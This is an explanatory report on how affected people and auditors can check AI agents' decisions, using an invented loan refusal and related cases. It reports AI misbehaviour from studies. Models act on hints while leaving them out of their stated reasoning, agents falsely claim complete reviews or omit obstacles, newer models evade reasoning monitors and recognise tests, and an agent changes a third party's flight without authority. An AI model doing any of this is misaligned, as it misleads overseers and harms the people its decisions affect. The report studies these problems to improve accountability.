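A match in a frozen replay from a sealed record is good evidence that the bank's record is intact, because tampering would break the seal and a missing answer would probably stop the replay. Matching live reruns are good evidence that the agent is stable, because an unstable agent would probably produce at least one different result, given enough runs. If the claim is about the past, the reruns have to use the version that made the decision. When the rule and the file are also sealed, a match can help show that the bank applied the same rule to everyone.

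Matching reruns don't support any claim by the bank that the refusal was correct, lawful or due to her debts. They would match just as well if the file was wrong, the rule was illegal or the agent had relied on her postcode.

A mismatch shows that something differed between the runs, but not what. The investigator can narrow it down by first replaying all model and tool outputs from the record, then letting one part at a time run live. If the result changes even when every output comes from the record, the cause is in the program or the record. If it changes only once the model runs live, the cause is the model, through sampling, server arithmetic or an update. If it changes only once the tools run live too, the likely cause is new information. Each live stage needs several runs, because a single change could be due to chance.

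A mismatch does not prove that the original refusal was wrong, because the woman may have paid off a debt since, or the new model may be wrong. But suppose the bank runs the original version ten times on the original file and gets six refusals and four approvals. Whatever the right answer was, the bank can no longer say that its lending rule settled her case, since another applicant with an identical file might have got the loan. That would give her a strong argument for a fresh decision by a person, and it can help her more than a match would help the bank.

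The remaining questions need other evidence. Documents can show whether the file is right, and a court can rule on the law. Reruns of the original version with only her debts changed can show whether her debts caused the refusal, and can also test the reason the agent gave.

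## Are an agent's stated reasons the ones it acted on?

When a scoring formula refuses an applicant, a person has to work out the reason from its weights, but a language model can write a reason itself. Suppose the bank's agent writes that the woman's debts were too high, and the bank copies that sentence into her refusal letter. The sentence may give the reason the agent acted on, or it may just be what lenders usually write when they refuse people.

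### Reasons written before, with and after the action

Many models write out reasoning before they act. The loan agent might go through the woman's income, her debts and the lending policy before it outputs a refusal. It may also write something as it acts, such as the refusal letter or a note for the file. If a loan officer later asks why it refused her, the model reads the transcript and writes a new answer.

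A model generates each token from the text before it, so the refusal can depend on reasoning written before it but not on a letter written afterwards. The order of the fields in the bank's form may determine which of these the bank has. If the agent has to fill in "decision" before "reason", it has already refused her when it starts writing the reason.

A frozen replay returns the stored reason whether or not it is true. If the woman's postcode made the difference but the agent wrote "debts too high", every frozen replay will return those same words. A live rerun is not much better, since a model that tends to give debts as its reason will probably do so again.

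The trace can still expose false statements about what the agent did. If the agent writes that it read an applicant's payslip, an auditor can look for the call that opened it. But "I refused her because of her debts" is a claim about a cause, and an auditor would have to run an experiment to check it.

### How to test a stated reason

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding or removing one factor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common version. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint in front, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model did not choose the first time. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

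The same method works on a loan. Suppose the woman's file contains a remark from a call-centre employee that she was "difficult on the phone". The bank's policy gives such remarks no weight, and the refusal letter mentions only her debts. An investigator takes the version of the agent that refused her and runs it 30 times on each of three files, with these invented results:

| File | Refusals in 30 runs | Refusals with reasons that mention the remark |
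|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 2 |
| Remark deleted | 9 | 0 |
| Debts cut to well below the limit, remark kept | 22 | 3 |

Deleting the remark, which the letter doesn't mention, prevents about 15 of the 24 refusals. Only two of the 24 refusals mention the remark, so in at least 13 cases it led to a refusal but the agent left it out of its reasons. Deleting the debts, which the letter does cite, prevents only two refusals, and that difference could easily be chance.

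The investigator still can't be sure what happened in the woman's own case. If the remark never makes the agent more lenient, the chance that it caused her refusal is about 15 in 24, or 63%. That is more likely than not, but 30 runs per file give only a rough estimate.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to ordinary conversations, where nobody had planted a hint. In one, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, the names misled the model into misstating the range of numbers the function returns. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which doesn't change how the program works, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

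### Hints that models used but did not mention

These experiments follow a design that Miles Turpin and colleagues used in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions along with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the written reasoning did not mention the cue.

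Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt told them to. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rate was lower for many kinds of hint, and *Mind the GAP* (2026) summarizes the study's result as fewer than 20%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports that some reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while choosing the hinted answer.

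Other results are more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though it covered only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. If a hint leads a model to examine option C more closely and find a good argument for it, that argument is part of the real cause of the answer, even if the model never mentions the hint. Searching for the hint's wording can also overstate faithfulness, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its answer.

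Experimenters can test whether an agent acts on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning and seeing whether the action changes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) did this with two small Qwen models acting as agents that managed log files. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether one file was locked. Without written reasoning, the lock had little effect on the agents' actions. The smaller model moved the file in 4 of 114 cases when it was locked and in only 18 when it was unlocked. When an agent was given the reasoning written for the opposite case, its action tended to follow that reasoning rather than the facts in its history.

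So the reasoning affected what these agents did. This is compatible with the hint experiments, because reasoning can affect an action and still omit something that shaped the reasoning. If the call-centre remark made the loan agent examine the woman's debts more harshly, its paragraph about debts would have contributed to the refusal but would still be a misleading explanation, because it left out the remark.

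The apparent size of the problem also depends on how researchers measure it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in a social simulation generally carried out the decisions they stated, but often drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. The measured mismatch between statement and action varied about tenfold depending on whether researchers identified the stated decision by a crude search for the last matching phrase or by a tag in which the agent had to state it explicitly. A bank that wants to check its agent's reasons should require such a tag.

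### When the influence comes from a tool

Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message, but a loan agent gets most of what it knows about an applicant from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often leave a hint out of their stated reasoning when it comes from a tool.

Gema and colleagues wrote scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added signs of the user's political views. These signs were either a summary of the views or raw emails that revealed them, and they appeared in the user's message in some runs and in the result of a tool call in others. The researchers then checked whether the model's answer fitted the user's views and whether its reasoning included a stated intention to tailor the answer to those views.

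If F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and R is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision to do so, the share that follow it silently is

F × (1 − R)

For example, if F is 50% and R is 30%, 35% of all answers follow the preference without a record. Gema and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, and in every one the silent share was higher for tool results than for user messages, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Raw emails generally produced more silent answers than a plain summary. A credit file is more like the emails, because the agent has to work out what the entries imply about the applicant.

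A bank might try to solve this by instructing its agent to list everything that influenced it. Gema and colleagues tested a similar instruction, which told models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap between how open the models were about tool results and about user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In the three Qwen models, it narrowed mainly because they became less open about user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

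The experiment has some limits as evidence about agents. The experimenters wrote the tool calls into the transcript, so the models did not choose what to look up. Other AI models judged the reasoning, and two judges agreed substantially but not completely. The questions concerned opinions rather than benefits or loans. But all 15 models, from eight families, erred in the same direction, so a bank would need its own evidence before assuming its agent is an exception.

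Agents may also act without the evidence their stated reasons require. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes experiments that altered the information an agent's tools returned. Some agents retrieved relevant information but acted even when the decisive evidence was missing. If a loan agent refuses the woman "because of her credit report" and still refuses her when the report comes back without the damaging entry, the report was probably not the reason.

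### Notes that leave out what went wrong

The letter or note an agent writes with its action usually describes the work as well as the result. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared such descriptions with the traces. They gave 12 current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, sets of files to review, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. Each model was asked to report how it did the review, and every set was small enough for it to read in full. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file.

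By this lenient standard, the agents left files unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, falsely claiming a complete review in 409 and failing to disclose the gap in another 213. No model accurately disclosed its gaps in even half of its incomplete runs. The false claims of a complete review also hid real failures, because the agents that made them missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

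OpenAI found a related problem in its own models in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

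An omission of this kind could badly mislead someone who claims a benefit. Suppose the agent can't open the report from a woman's specialist because the file is damaged, and then writes that her medical evidence is insufficient. She would look for a better specialist, when she only needs to send the file again. The trace would contain the failed attempt, so ordinary software could compare each letter with the trace, without rerunning the model, and stop any letter that relies on a document the agent never opened. This check is probably the cheapest improvement a bank or agency can make to its letters, although it can't detect a false claim about what caused the decision.

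### Asking the agent afterwards

An answer written after a complaint can't have influenced the decision, and it conflicts with the rule against after-the-fact reasons. It could still be informative if the model had special knowledge of its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues looked for such knowledge by training models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their own behaviour.

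Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. The training improved the models' predictions considerably, but each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. Both models are small, and other researchers have found some self-knowledge in a narrower test with planted hints. But for now, a bank has little reason to prefer the agent's own answer to that of any other competent reader of the transcript.

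Reading the model's internal state did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three tools that turn a model's internal activity into descriptions people can read, and asked it which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The investigator's predictions were no more accurate with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools often picked up the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never indicated that one had caused the other.

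### People misreport their reasons too

In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None gave the pair's position as the reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with the same theories an observer would use. Karvonen and colleagues found something similar in their two models.

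These studies don't show that people and models are equally unreliable at explaining their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson thought people's reports were often accurate when the real cause was obvious and plausible. Experimenters studying either group choose influences that are easy to overlook or embarrassing to admit, so neither set of results gives the error rate for routine decisions. A loan officer can also remember things that never reached the file, and she risks her job if she lies about them.

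A bank could fairly compare the agent with a group of its own loan officers by giving both the same several hundred invented applications, with the call-centre remark added to a random half. If the remark raised refusals among both, the researchers could compare how often each mentioned it. The agent could assess both versions of every application, but an officer who had seen one version could not judge the other without being influenced by the first, so the result would describe the officers as a group.

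### Evidence, or a reason in law?

People who want to use written reasoning as evidence can argue that it affected what agents did in *Computation, Not Memory* and that it suggests what to test. An investigator who reads that the agent cited gaps in the woman's employment as a concern would know to test changes to the employment dates first. The reasoning can also contain an admission, though models often leave such things out. If the agent wrote that her postcode made her a bad risk, her lawyer would have strong grounds to demand a review.

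A factor's absence from the reasoning is much weaker evidence. A bank can't show that postcode played no part by pointing out that it doesn't appear in the reasoning. Gema and colleagues measured how much the reasoning helps a monitor, in this case another AI model that looks for answers tailored to a user's views. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, adding the reasoning raised the monitor's score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the influence came from the user, and brought no clear gain when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly in both cases.

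Sceptics would go further and deny that such text can serve as a reason in law. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) summarises research suggesting that an agent's plans and its stated grounds for using a tool may be plausible justifications that did not determine the outcome. The trend among the newest models also favours the sceptics. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's finding that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because the model had more control over what it wrote. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays the company's finding that the next version was even better at evading monitoring in some tests.

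How much it matters whether an agent's stated reasons are the ones it acted on depends on what the law requires. An American lender has to disclose its actual reasons for refusing credit, and the CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". A letter that gives other reasons fails both standards, however sensible it sounds. A public authority has to state grounds that it adopts and can defend, so an official could take a ground from the agent's draft, check it against the evidence and the statute, and adopt it. But if she signs the draft without checking it, the authority has adopted a ground that may have had nothing to do with the refusal.

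The sceptics are right that a bank shouldn't present an agent's stated reasoning as the cause of a decision without testing it. But their evidence doesn't justify discarding the reasoning, particularly when it may help the applicant. Any part of it that counts against the bank deserves more weight than a part that supports the bank.

### Testing a reason before sending it

A bank could settle much of the dispute for its own agent by testing reasons on a preserved copy of the system before sending them. For the woman's letter, it would lower her debts to below the limit in the test and see whether most of the refusals disappear. It would then restore the debts, remove details that should not count, such as her postcode and the call-centre remark, and see whether the refusals remain. If either check failed, a loan officer would decide the application afresh and write their own reasons.

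These tests would miss some causes. If the debts and the remark were each enough for a refusal, removing only one would not change the decision, so the bank should also try removing both. The tests would also miss any factor that nobody suspected. An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test, so the altered file should look just like a real one. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

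The tests need not be expensive. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each investigation of 5 to 15 experiments, and cheaper models could do the work for less than a tenth of that. They studied single responses, so testing an agent that makes dozens of calls per run would cost more. A bank could test every refusal with a few runs, and investigate a random sample and all complaints more thoroughly.

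The test results should go into the record with the agent's stated reason. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" for each outcome, with a summary of the agent's plan, its tool calls and results, and fingerprints of the evidence. They treat an explanation's faithfulness and its usefulness to the recipient as separate goals. If the packet also included the test results, an auditor could see how many of the bank's letters had passed, and the woman's lawyer could see whether hers had.

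## Can people affected by an agent's action use what they are given?

Testing an agent's reason before sending it helps only people who get a letter. Agents also cancel orders, close complaints and freeze accounts without notifying anyone. The person affected may not notice for weeks, and may never have dealt with the agent or the company behind it.

Suppose a man asks his AI agent to postpone a family holiday by a week. The agent changes the flights of all four travellers, including his sister, who can't take that week off work. She finds out when she tries to check in for her original flight. It is hard to say whether the decision to move her was made when her brother typed his request, when the agent took "family" to include her, or when the booking site accepted the change.

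The evidence is also spread across several parties. The brother has the conversation, the agent's supplier has the trace, and another company may run the model. The booking site has a log of the request, the airline has the new reservation, and the sister has an old confirmation email. If the supplier reran the request, the agent might well move all four travellers again, which would show how it interprets "family holiday". But the sister objects that her brother had no authority to move her flight, and rerunning the agent can't establish what she had agreed to.

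### What published descriptions of agents leave out

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined how much the public can learn about such situations. They collected 63 public documents about agents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One coder recorded whether each document described certain functions clearly, partly or not at all. A route of challenge counted as clear only if a person could use it to dispute an action and get a review or a remedy, so a feedback form was not enough.

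Forty of the documents clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 clearly described traces or other monitoring. Only six clearly described a pause before a consequential action, two described a way to repair the action's effects, and one described a way to challenge it. That one was a general framework for designing contestable AI, so no document about an actual agent system clearly described a way to challenge what the agent did.

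Thirty documents clearly acknowledged effects on people other than the user. Shi and DiFranzo report that these people rarely got notice, standing to complain, a way to bring a challenge, or an action identifier (a reference that lets an outsider point to the exact event). They did not score notice, standing or identifiers separately, so "rarely" is their reading of the documents, not a count.

Researchers introducing a coding agent have little reason to describe a complaints desk, and an airline may have a good one that no engineering note mentions. As Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge, their study therefore can't show how many companies lack an appeal procedure. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and no second coder checked the results. Still, the sister can only use a procedure she can find, and the public descriptions would not help her find one.

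Shi and DiFranzo propose following each consequential action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. The sister's case goes wrong at the permission stage, because access to a shared booking is not permission to change everyone's plans. A checkpoint that showed her brother all four names before the change might have prevented the mistake. Shi and DiFranzo argue that actions that are harder to repair should have stronger checks beforehand. An explanation won't get the sister's seat back if another passenger has since bought it.

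### Which of an agent's steps is a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Neither *SCHUFA* nor *Dun & Bradstreet* involved an agent, so the courts have not had to say which of an agent's steps count as such decisions.

Suppose a bank's agent looks up a customer's payments, labels them suspicious and freezes her account. The lookup changes nothing for her, but the freeze stops her from using money the bank owes her, which is a legal effect, and may leave her unable to pay her rent. The Dutch authority's 2026 decision against Uber supports treating a block as significant when it cuts off someone's income. The label is harder to classify. If the agent only passes it to an employee, who nearly always freezes accounts with that label, the label is probably the decision by the reasoning in SCHUFA.

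The same tool call can have very different effects. An agent that cancels an order for a novel causes a small nuisance, but one that cancels an order for a wheelchair repair may confine someone to her home. A company that sorts its agent's actions into decisions and routine steps therefore has to consider what an order was for, as well as which tool the agent called.

Minor steps can also add up to a significant decision. Suppose a customer complains that a thief took €900 from her account. The bank's agent gives the complaint low priority, asks for a police report she has already sent, records that she did not reply within ten days, and closes the case. Only the last step ends her claim within the bank. But if the bank explains only that step, it will tell her that she failed to reply, and she won't learn that the agent overlooked her report. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure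 "actually applied", so the better reading is that the bank must also explain the earlier steps that led to the closure.

Article 22 protects the people whose data an organisation processes, whether or not they are its customers. The sister in the holiday example could in principle rely on it against a company that made a significant automated decision about her. She probably couldn't use it against her brother, because the GDPR does not cover what a private person does for purely personal purposes. Each company involved could also reply that it only carried out somebody else's instruction.

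### What a record has to let people do

If the bank's system shows the complaint about the theft as "closed", a colleague may later read this as "unfounded", when it only meant that ten days had passed. Brandes is concerned with this kind of misreading, in which an organisation keeps the evidence and the outcome but loses the step between them. He calls a record sufficient if it is true and serves four uses. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to

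- explain why the case got its status,
- bound the status, meaning work out what it does and doesn't establish,
- re-derive the decision, or see why that is impossible, and
- challenge it.

A replay mainly helps with the third use. Brandes accepts a plain statement that a decision can't be repeated because it involved somebody's judgement, since a reader who knows this is better off than one who assumes a computer calculated the result.

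From the four uses, he derived ten questions that a record must contain answers to. He then applied them to the statements of reasons that online platforms must give under the Digital Services Act. Platforms file a version of each statement in a public database, which held more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026. The table lists the questions in shortened form, whether the database has a place for each answer, and how many of the 25 statements he examined contained a full answer.

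| Question | Uses that need it | Place in the database | Full answers (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who claimed what? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Partly | 7 |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | Explain, bound | No | 0 |
| What material was considered? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Yes | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Yes | 7 |
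| What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | Yes | 25 |
| What does the status not establish? | Bound | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | No | 1 |
| Can the decision be re-derived? | Re-derive | No | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge | No | 0 |

The platforms always identified themselves and the restriction, but usually didn't explain why the item broke the rule. In one of the better statements, the platform named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but didn't use, so its developer would know what to fix or dispute. If a statement only repeats the category of the violation, the recipient has nothing to check.

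The zero for routes of challenge may reflect a gap in the public database. Platforms must tell the affected user how to seek redress, but the database has no field for that information. Brandes read only the public versions, so users may have received instructions that he couldn't see. An outside researcher or journalist who relies on the database can't tell whether users received them.

The sample is also small. The statements came from 25 platforms, and 23 of them came from a single day. A language model coded the statements under written rules, and Brandes checked its grades, but no independent person repeated the work. The results depend heavily on what counts as specific. Under the original standard, 18 statements failed to explain why the item fell under the rule. That number rises to 24 under a stricter standard, adopted after the first 13 statements had been read, which rejects phrases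 such as "Photo Quality Issue". Most statements were vague under both standards, but the exact share does not mean much.

### A false record that passes every check

Software can check that a decision record has all its parts, and Brandes tested how useful that check is. He took a format for decision records that he had written earlier and emptied every field that the format allowed to be empty. The resulting record was still valid, although it named no claim, rule or way to challenge the decision. He then added checks for empty fields and for contradictions between fields, such as a rule that relies on evidence missing from the record.

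These checks caught the defects he had designed them to catch. But he also wrote a false record. In the true one, people labelling an item for a dataset had disagreed, and a reviewer settled the matter. In the false one, the vote was unanimous and the remaining doubts were gone. It passed every check, and a person reading it would have found nothing wrong either.

A second invented record was truthful, but the decision in it was wrong. A system had taken a rule about changes made after a medical study began and applied it to a change made before then. This record passed the software checks too, but a reader could find the mistake because the record contained both the rule and the dates.

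The agent's record of the theft complaint could fail in either way. If it states that the customer sent a report on 3 May but that the agent closed the case on 12 May for lack of one, she can spot the contradiction. If it falsely states that she sent nothing, it is consistent, and she needs evidence from elsewhere, such as her email provider's copy of the message. A second record that the decider doesn't control is the obvious source of such evidence.

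For this reason, the scattered evidence in the holiday example can help the sister. Dealing with several companies is a burden, but the agent's supplier did not write the booking site's log, so she can use it to check the supplier's trace. If the trace shows that the agent asked to change three tickets and the log shows four, she has found a discrepancy that neither company's records would have revealed alone. Letting one company rewrite all the evidence into a single file would be a mistake, because she could no longer make this comparison.

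### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado will give people a right to human review of some automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists the areas covered as education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the technology's output need only be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect the outcome. An agent that freezes bank accounts will probably be covered, but one that changes flights or cancels shop orders will not, however much trouble it causes.

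Under Colorado's new law on automated decision-making technology, a company must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. The person affected may have wrong facts corrected and may ask for "meaningful human review" to the extent this is "commercially reasonable". According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output.

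The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect, as the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page explains. His department filed a draft in August, revised it on 6 October and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives the best idea of what "commercially reasonable" might mean. A company would weigh seven factors:

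- the type of review,
- the size of the harm,
- whether the harm can be reversed,
- what a reviewer could learn from the evidence,
- the company's size and capacity,
- the cost and feasibility of the review, and
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The company would have to prove with specific evidence that a review is not reasonable. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need. Its example is a low-income tenant whose landlord won't renew the lease.

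The burden of proof is the most useful part for the affected person, because the company knows what a review costs and she doesn't. The last factor is worrying because a company that replaces its loan officers with an agent will soon have few qualified reviewers, and could cite the shortage it created. The presumption may also leave out many frozen accounts. A bank can unfreeze an account at any time, so it could call the harm reversible even if the customer has lost her home in the meantime.

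One example in the draft comes close to accepting a replay as human review. A system refuses a shopper's application for a store credit card at the till, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. The draft says the reviewer need not look at the underlying evidence. This fits badly with a statute that tells reviewers to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. If her score is below the threshold because it includes a stranger's debts, replaying the decision on a system that works properly will repeat the refusal.

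The same draft is more careful elsewhere. In the tenant's case, the system counted violations of the rental agreement but had no information that an investigation had cleared her of them. The draft requires the reviewer to consider her evidence, because checking the system would be pointless when it still lacked that information. When someone corrects her data, the company has to rerun the decision with the correct data, which is useful because the result can change.

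The draft would also require the reviewer to give reasons, within 45 days, that respond to the person's evidence. The company would have to suspend the unfavourable outcome until the reviewer responds, where possible. Unfreezing an account could be risky, since a thief might empty it, and "where possible" probably lets a bank keep the freeze. The customer could then wait six weeks for her money.

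People can't sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law's starting date.

California's new rules start on the same day. They cover fewer systems, because they apply only to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. But Zweifel-Keegan notes that, with some exceptions, they require businesses to offer either a way to opt out of automated decisions or an appeal to a person who can overturn them.

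### Hong Kong and the customer who disputes the rule

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, has published a discussion paper on agents in banking. It sets out preliminary views and creates no new duties. According to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, the discussion paper proposes that banks tell customers about agents, offer human help and review, keep meaningful human oversight, and make agents' actions traceable.

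That article summarises a response to the paper, written by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas. Thornhill proposes judging a bank by whether the customer can identify an important ground for the agent's action, investigate it, and get a reasoned answer from someone able to act on the result. Thornhill illustrates this with an invented customer, Mei Lau, who earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 a month from a continuing contract for services. She applies for a loan that requires an income of HK$30,000 a month.

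In one version, the agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts. The refusal states which category the agent excluded, so she can explain what the payments are. A reviewer reads her bank statements and the contract, corrects the error and withdraws the ground for refusal, without needing to examine the model.

In the other version, the bank's rule excludes contracts that the client can end with less than 90 days' notice, and Mei's allows 30. The agent has applied the rule correctly. She accepts this but asks why such a contract should count as zero when she has already received three regular payments. The reviewer can't find the bank's reason for the rule. Rather than make one up, he asks the department responsible. He records her objection as open, and the refusal stands for now.

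A replay could confirm the calculation in the second version, but Mei isn't disputing it. Thornhill's separation of "calculation checked" from "objection answered" is valuable because a bank could easily close the case after checking the calculation. The separation also requires a written justification for the rule and a person who will defend it, which many customer service departments can't provide.

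### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Businesses object that such duties are expensive and sometimes impossible to meet. Crenshaw (2026) makes this argument on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He complains that Colorado has not estimated the costs and asks for at least twelve months to prepare after the final rules appear.

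Much of Crenshaw's criticism concerns information held by other companies. Colorado's October draft would require a company to name the sources of a person's data, and would presume that it knows where its suppliers got their data. A company that doesn't hold the relevant data would have fifteen days to give the person a list of everyone who does. Crenshaw would let companies disclose categories, such as "public records", and trace data only one step back.

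He is probably right that a small landlord can't trace a data broker's sources in two weeks. But a category such as "public records" is not much use to the person affected, because it doesn't tell her whom to ask to correct an error. It would be fairer for the landlord to name the broker, and for the broker to answer for its own sources. Categories are also poor reasons for a decision. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of comments filed with Colorado, Thornhill contrasts "employment information" with a statement that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve. An applicant with two years' experience in the field can dispute the second.

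Crenshaw's objection about causation is stronger. The October draft presumes that a system influenced a decision if the person deciding reviewed its output and reached the same result. As he says, this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may agree with the system for independent reasons. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and companies could rebut it with records of an independent review. The company should have to provide this evidence because the applicant cannot find out how closely an employee followed the software.

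On trade secrets, Crenshaw argues that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. Someone with thousands of scores might manage it, but an applicant with one score would learn very little. The August draft offers a reasonable compromise by letting a developer withhold a trade secret if it gives the legal basis and provides enough other information to meet its duties. A company that withholds something from the affected person must tell her.

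The August draft also deals with chains of suppliers, but only in part. A company that builds a product on another firm's language model would have to collect that firm's documentation and pass it on to its customers. A bank using the product would then learn how the model works and what its limits are, but it would not get the trace of a particular case, which may exist only on a supplier's server. The bank would have to secure access to traces in its contracts before anyone complains.

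The privacy objection comes from people who want more accountability as well as from companies. A full trace of the holiday booking would show the sister her brother's messages and perhaps his payment details. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each person a different view of the same event. The sister would see only the change to her own ticket, the authority claimed for it, the company responsible and how to correct it. An auditor could see more, and a shared action identifier would connect the two views. They also propose that companies keep records for a limited time that depends on the type of action, and for longer once a dispute begins.

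Keeping more records may also tempt companies to make them look better than they are. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Statements in the Digital Services Act database include milder examples. One platform filled the field for the facts it relied on with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted it had copied a date into a required field so that the database would accept the statement.

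Privacy and consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), have urged Colorado to strengthen its rules. The law has not taken effect, so neither these groups nor the Chamber can cite results yet.

### The missing field evidence

None of these works tested whether affected people can use what they receive. Shi and DiFranzo studied documents, Brandes did not ask any readers to explain or challenge a decision from his records, and Thornhill's customers are fictional. Shi and DiFranzo call for interviews and complaint audits to find out whether people who never used an agent receive notice of its actions, understand that notice, find the responsible company and get a correction.

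Complaints alone would be a misleading source, because people who never learned of an action don't complain about it. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels 1,000 orders and 400 of the customers find out in time. If half of them can identify the company responsible, half of those get a review, and 70% of the reviews succeed, the company corrects 70 mistakes. Its complaint statistics would show a success rate of 70%, although it had corrected only 7% of the errors. Better reviewers who corrected 90% of the cases they saw would help another 20 people. Telling all 1,000 customers in time would help another 105, if the other rates stayed the same.

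Researchers would therefore have to start from a company's log of actions, draw a random sample, and contact the people affected, including those who weren't customers. They could ask what each person knew about the action and whether it was wrong, and follow what happened when people objected. They would also have to check the log against an independent source, such as the suppliers' own records, or the study would miss every action the company had failed to record.

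## A worked example: one refused loan, five possible errors

An invented case lets us compare these methods on the same refusal. A bank's agent fetches a woman's debts from a credit bureau and opens the payslips she has uploaded. It records monthly debt payments of €1,450 and a monthly income of €3,400, a ratio of 0.426. The bank's limit is 0.40, so the agent refuses her the loan. Its letter gives both amounts, the ratio and the limit.

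The refusal contains one hidden error, which could be any of these:

- Outdated debt: the bureau still lists a loan she had repaid before applying. Her payments are really €1,250, a ratio of 0.368.
- Unlawful limit: the figures are right, but the law in her country forbids lenders to refuse people on a fixed ratio alone.
- Skipped payslip: she has a second job that pays €300 a month. In four runs out of five, the agent opens both payslips, calculates a ratio of 0.392 and approves her. In one run out of five, it opens only the first and refuses.
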